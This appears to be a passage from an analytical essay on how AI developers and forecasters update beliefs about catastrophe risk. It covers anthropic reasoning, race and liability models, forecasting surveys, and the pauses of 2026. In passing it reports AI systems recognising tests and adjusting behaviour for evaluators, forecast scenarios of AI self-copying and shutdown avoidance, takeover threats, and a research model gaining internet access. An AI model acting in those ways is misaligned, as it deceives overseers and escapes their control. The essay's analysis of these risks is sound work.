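The rivals may seem to agree for a long time before their beliefs move apart. After 100 tests with 70 failures, a failure rate of 70% is hard to tell from 75%, and both rivals are more than 99% sure of danger. After 5,000 tests with the same failure rate, the pessimist can tell the difference, and their belief in danger has returned to 67%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when people are only slightly unsure what the signals mean, their beliefs can become and stay close for long periods before diverging.

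Their main theorem is that some very small doubt about what the signals mean can always produce lasting disagreement, even between two people who expect the same frequencies. Disagreement can last if these people think large errors in their own account are rare but not extremely rare (technically, a distribution with polynomial tails), but it disappears if they think the chance of an error falls exponentially with its size.

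Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a stronger result than expected can be a reason to trust a test less. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue everywhere in the country would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. Similarly, a developer whose model passed every safety test might wonder whether the model had recognised the tests.

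A disaster-free record can leave developers divided about the risk of catastrophe. Two developers may both expect no catastrophe next year, one because it thinks AI is harmless and the other because it thinks today's systems are too weak to cause one. A year without a catastrophe then fits both views and doesn't settle whether stronger systems are dangerous.

### Whether survivors can count their survival as evidence

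The clean-record formula treats each year without a catastrophe as evidence of safety. But if the catastrophe would have killed everyone, nobody could have observed anything except a clean record. Some researchers think this makes survival worthless as evidence. If they are right, a long record without such a catastrophe shouldn't reassure anyone, and a rival who started at 60% should stay there.

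Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) made this argument about cosmic disasters that could destroy the Earth. Life's survival for nearly four billion years doesn't by itself show that such disasters are rare, because any observers would find that their own species had survived, however common the disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the ages of planets, and estimated that a habitable planet is sterilised at most about once in a billion years.

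Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other disasters that might or might not be fatal. They concluded that the historical record makes such events look rarer than they are. For instance, suppose each period has a 50% chance of an eruption and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Histories with few eruptions are much more likely to leave survivors. On average, survivors find eruptions in one period out of eleven, so the true rate is 5.5 times the one they observe.

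The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should still trust the observed rate. The 5.5-fold figure describes what survivors would see if the true rate were 50%, but survivors need to infer the likely true rate from what they see. A world where half of all periods bring an eruption is very unlikely to have any survivors.

Suppose survivors look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. They are comparing two possible values for the true eruption rate, 50% and one in eleven.

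- The lower rate makes survival 281 times likelier.
- Given that life survived, the higher rate makes a single eruption 3.9 times likelier.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

An observer who counted eruptions and ignored survival would also get 72 to 1. Thomas explains that once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none of them was fatal is the same whatever the eruption rate, so survival gives no further evidence about the rate. In Thomas's view, the shadow argument includes the correction that survivors need to make for their luck but leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides.

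Ćirković and colleagues go further about disasters that would certainly kill everyone, saying we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for them. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, so it would take life's long survival as evidence that fatal disasters are rare. Someone on Earth knows the same facts about Earth's history. The only other thing they know is which of the two observers they are, and that seems to have no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

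A choice between two technologies also suggests that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose one is harmless and the other has a 90% chance of killing everyone in each year of use, but nobody knows which is which. A society that picks one at random and keeps it for a second year has about a 50% chance of surviving both years, while one that switches after the first year has a 10% chance. A society that survives the first year therefore has a reason to keep the same technology, which it would not have if survival were no evidence.

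The dispute isn't completely settled. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, and expects this assumption to be controversial. The anthropic shadow would also return if there were a great many inhabited planets and people reasoned as if they were a random observer at this exact stage of a planet's history, because someone would then be alive to observe a disaster-free record however high the risk was. But it is hard to justify choosing that comparison group over any other.

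Thomas's reply seems the stronger argument, which means the clean-record formula holds for terminal catastrophes too. The dispute makes little difference for AI. With the earlier hazard rate of 0.02 a year, five clean years lower a 50% belief to 48%, while someone who accepted the shadow argument would stay at 50%. The shadow argument doesn't apply to the absence of smaller disasters, since people would have survived to record them.

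### An optimist and a pessimist in the same game

Suppose the two players in Keller and Rady's example have different priors. One puts the probability of danger at 60% and the other at 80%. Each knows the other's belief but does not treat it as evidence. As before, a breakdown harms only the player whose technology fails.

As an approximation, suppose each rival acts as it would alone, using the technology when its belief is below 75%. The optimist starts at once and the pessimist waits. If no breakdown occurs, the pessimist starts after about 1.4 years, when its belief has fallen to 75%.

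This approximation leaves out free-riding. The pessimist knows the optimist will continue unless there is a breakdown, so it does better to keep watching until its belief falls to 62.5%, the cutoff given earlier for joining a rival. That takes 4.4 years. The optimist's belief is below 62.5% from the start, so it has no reason to wait.

By its own estimate, the pessimist is better off with a rival it considers reckless. Its expected lifetime loss is 9.1, compared with 10 if the rival shared its 80% belief, because both would then stay safe and learn nothing. Differences in belief can therefore overcome the reluctance to go first.

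This changes if the first breakdown is a terminal catastrophe for both players. Suppose the loss is 300, and the optimist puts the danger at 4% and the pessimist at 20%. The optimist is below its 5% cutoff, so it uses the technology. The pessimist's expected cost then rises from 10 to about 45, even if it responds as well as it can. The less worried player now decides how much risk both run, and the pessimist's caution doesn't protect either of them.

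An agreement to hold back has the same weakness. In the earlier example based on *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that started at 60% stopped holding back after a third developer had gone about two years without a disaster. If one of them had started at 90%, its belief would have fallen only to 86% by then, but the other would be ready to race and the worried firm might have to follow. The agreement lasts only as long as the more optimistic firm stays worried, whatever the average of their beliefs.

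### When developers are more optimistic than society

Guerreiro and colleagues build a difference in beliefs into a model of regulation with one developer and no rivals. The developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm its system may do to other people, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. A trial gives both sides new information, but neither side changes its beliefs just because the other disagrees.

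Economists often recommend making whoever causes a harm pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and society agree about the risk. If they disagree, the developer expects to pay too little.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a system would earn its developer 10 and, if it is dangerous, would do 30 of harm to others. Society puts the chance of danger at 50%, so it expects 15 of harm and would rather keep the system off the market. The developer puts the chance at 20%. Even if it must pay for all the harm, it expects to pay only 6, so it releases the system.

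The regulator could deter this developer by raising the penalty above 50, but that would also stop some systems worth releasing. If society and a different developer both put the danger at 30%, the expected harm is 9, but the developer would expect to pay at least 15. And no penalty would deter a developer that was certain its system was safe.

Charging in advance for the harm that society expects works better, because the charge no longer depends on the developer's forecast. In the example, a charge of 15 would stop the release. But an optimistic developer will still want to include too many people in the trial, because it expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of people in the trial, a developer who expects twice as much benefit from the results as society does will want a trial four times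 as large.

The regulator could correct this with a further tax, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer was. If it asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

The trial stage that Guerreiro and colleagues propose avoids this problem because the regulator limits its size directly. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the limit, so they all choose the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues think the European Union's bans and supervised trials suit a world in which developers and regulators disagree, while the American reliance on liability suits one in which developers know more about the risks than regulators do.

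The recommendation depends on whose beliefs are used to judge outcomes, and Guerreiro and colleagues always use society's. If the developer's optimism were correct, the same limits would delay a useful technology. The model gives no way to tell whether society or the developer is right.

Liability would probably work less well with a rival. Suppose two developers could release the system in the example, and one puts the danger at 20% and the other at 50%. If they must pay for any harm, the developer at 50% expects to lose 5 and stays out, while the developer at 20% expects to gain 4 and goes ahead. Liability would then leave the market to the developer that takes the danger less seriously.

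## How beliefs and conduct have changed as AI has advanced

People have now had several years of experience with powerful AI, so we can check whether their views have converged and whether developers have reacted to each other's failures. The evidence on beliefs is better, mainly because the Forecasting Research Institute has asked people with opposing views of AI what would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

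*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an almost permanent collapse. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the estimates don't represent expert opinion in general.

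The participants debated online for eight weeks and held regular calls in which each had to summarise an opponent's view. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could state the other side's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

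The participants also forecast several events that might happen by 2030 and said what they would think of the risk if each one happened. The table gives some of the median answers. The median risk estimates at the start were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
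| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
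| An enforced international agreement pauses AI research for six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |

Each group would be moved most by a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would ignore the safety researchers altogether.

The event in the first row did most to bring the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that finding out whether it had happened would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Most of that would come from learning that it had not happened. The concerned group's median would then fall from 25% to 22.8%, while the sceptics, who never expected the event, would hardly move. Seven years in which testers found no such abilities would therefore lower the concerned group's median only as much as about seven months without a breakdown would in the earlier example with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year.

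If testers did find them, some of the concerned participants would conclude that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought, while others would be relieved that the tests had caught the problem in time.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. A decade without a catastrophe would tell a sceptic little if they expect the danger to arrive centuries from now.

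### Have estimates converged since?

In 2030 most of these questions will have answers, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much that should change anyone's view of the risk by 2100.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term forecasts whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. This record doesn't favor either group, so neither has much reason to move toward the other's estimate.

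Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The best repeated measurement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares how important the same people thought AI would be by 2040 when asked in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

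| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI's importance fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. Both groups raised their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. These forecasts don't measure beliefs about AI's danger, since people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity may still disagree about how likely it is to kill people.

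The panel's forecasts of catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) come from a single round in May and June 2026, so they can't show a trend. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

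This gives people a good reason to worry more even while no disaster occurs. Suppose an expert accepts those two figures and at first thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, which puts the overall risk at 6%. If the next year brings no catastrophe but persuades the expert that rapid progress is 90% likely, the estimate rises to 9.2%. The year without a disaster should itself lower the estimate only slightly, because the median expert put the risk by 2030 at only 1% even with rapid progress, so a safe year was likely either way.

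Forecasters on the panel also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release. Some thought it showed that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict a release soon. Others expected government restrictions to come later, because voluntary restraint by companies makes them less necessary.

### The disagreement of November 2026

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

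A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk for the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

Christiano's concern has grown even though no takeover has happened, because he is mainly watching what AI can do. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In 2023, neither of the institute's groups expected new mathematics from AI to change their view of the risk much. Three of the five researchers in the table above, who include Christiano,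 could still halve their estimates by 2030, but his warning makes that less likely.

He also puts limited trust in tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If so, some clean test results are falsely reassuring.

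In the same week as the lectures, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

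The mathematical results are consistent with both views. A proof is about as easy to check as any answer can be, so Kapoor and colleagues can accept every result and still doubt that AI will soon run a company or outwit a government. Christiano sees the same results as a sign that AI systems may soon surpass people at almost everything.

The two sides also disagree about whether slow adoption offers protection. It would if AI could become dangerous only after businesses and governments had come to depend on it. But Christiano thinks humans might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. In that case, the danger could arrive before most organisations had changed how they work.

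More years without a takeover would settle this disagreement only slowly. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Christiano's 10% for the coming year is right and that there is no risk at all. A year without a takeover would lower the observer's confidence in Christiano's figure from 50% to 47%. If the figure were instead the 50% estimate for three years of development at full speed, three such years without a takeover would lower confidence in it from 50% to 33%. Kapoor and colleagues are setting up a research organisation, STABL, to gather evidence on how far AI is speeding up its own development and what limits its effects. This evidence could distinguish between the two views much sooner than waiting to see whether a takeover happens.

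Christiano and Kapoor and colleagues also differ in what they propose. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. Otherwise, if a laboratory slowed down for safety, someone could steal its methods and race ahead. He admits few people share this view. Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence and consider society's resilience the most neglected. In the models' terms, better resilience could turn some terminal catastrophes into breakdowns.

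### A clean record from weak systems

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published a review for METR of Anthropic's risk report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Christiano expects capabilities to change, so this estimate does not necessarily contradict him. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

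If they are right, the clean-record formula should include only the time during which systems were capable of causing the disaster in question.

In the earlier example, five clean years lowered the probability of danger from 50% to 27%. If the systems were capable of causing a disaster only in the last six months, the probability falls only to 47.5%, and if they never were, it stays at 50%. Someone who extends the full five-year record to the next generation of models is counting years when the systems couldn't have caused a disaster as evidence of safety.

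### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

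OpenAI's pause followed a failure, as the models would predict, but in the simplest version of Keller and Rady's game the pause would have been permanent. OpenAI treated the incident as a fault in its safeguards, repaired them, and resumed after 11 days. The bandit models don't include this kind of learning, in which a developer finds out how to make the technology safer.

Anthropic slowed down even though it had not had a failure of its own. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that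 the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Neither OpenAI's pause nor Anthropic's delay shows a developer changing course because of what happened to a rival. OpenAI paused because of its own failure in September. Although Anthropic made its decision two months later, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The closest thing to a sign that AI companies are responding to incidents comes from their staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees have asked the United States to help them pace AI progress, and he remarks that the pleas have come after the warning shots. That suggests that incidents have affected opinion among people who build AI, but it doesn't show that any company has changed its plans.

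### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can show how people respond to a rival when everything else stays the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online raced in pairs as companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

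Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback. If a player chose unsafe development in every round, that risk reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned.

The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, if each player makes the same choice throughout.

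| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels of maximum risk, players who can only choose one policy for the whole race do better by matching their rival's.

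People did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, a comparison the researchers had planned. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's last move best predicted players' choices. When the two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

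The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other, and it depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't show cause and effect.

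Players in the experiment knew the risk of unsafe development and could see on the screen how much they and their rival had accumulated, so they learned nothing new about that risk from a rival's unsafe move. When they copied the move, they may have been trying to keep up or reciprocating. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, and it came after the last decision. The experiment therefore provides evidence about racing when the risk is known and private, but it can't show how people respond to a disaster-free record.

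Language models are not yet a good substitute for human players in such experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. Models that made unsafe choices at similar overall rates responded quite differently to their rivals, and a model could recite the rules correctly while losing track of the state of the race.

### What free-riding would look like

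A developer may be free-riding, which means waiting to learn from a rival's risk-taking. It may also be waiting because it is fixing its security, or because it is willing to hold back only as long as its rivals do. These delays look the same from outside at first, but they should end differently.

| Reason for waiting | If the rival also stops | If the rival goes ahead | If the rival then has a failure |
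|---|---|---|---|
| To finish its own safety work | Waits until the work is done | Waits until the work is done | Checks whether it has the same fault |
| To hold back as long as others do | Keeps waiting | Starts soon, so as not to fall behind | May stop again if the rival does |
| To learn from the rival | Has less reason to wait, and may start | Watches for a while, then starts if nothing goes wrong | Stays out |

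The first column gives the clearest test. In Keller and Rady's example, at a 70% probability of danger, each player wants to use the technology only if the other doesn't. A free-rider should therefore become more willing to take the risk when its rival stops. In a real race, though, a rival's pause is also a chance to get ahead, so a developer that speeds up then may just be competing for the market.

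Knowing whether a developer's delay depends on what it can learn from a rival would help distinguish free-riding from a desire for the market alone. A free-rider should wait longer when the rival's system is similar to its own and when the rival's results are easy to see. A developer that only wants the market should care about the size of the rival's lead, not whether the rival's incidents become public.

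The strongest evidence of free-riding would be a developer's record of its danger estimate and planned release date, written before a rival deployed a similar system. If the developer then delayed its release until the rival's first results came in, and moved the date according to those results, free-riding would be the best explanation. Evaluators with access to internal documents could look for this.

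Experimenters could also change the race game so that neither player knows the risk and setbacks happen during the race. In half of the pairs, players would see each other's setbacks, and in the other half they would see only their own. If players took fewer risks at the start when they could expect to learn from their rival, that would be direct evidence of free-riding.

By these standards, neither pause in 2026 looks like free-riding. OpenAI paused because of its own incident and resumed with new safeguards. Anthropic said it paused for security and alignment work. It named January as the earliest date for training to begin and did not tie that date to anything a rival might reveal.
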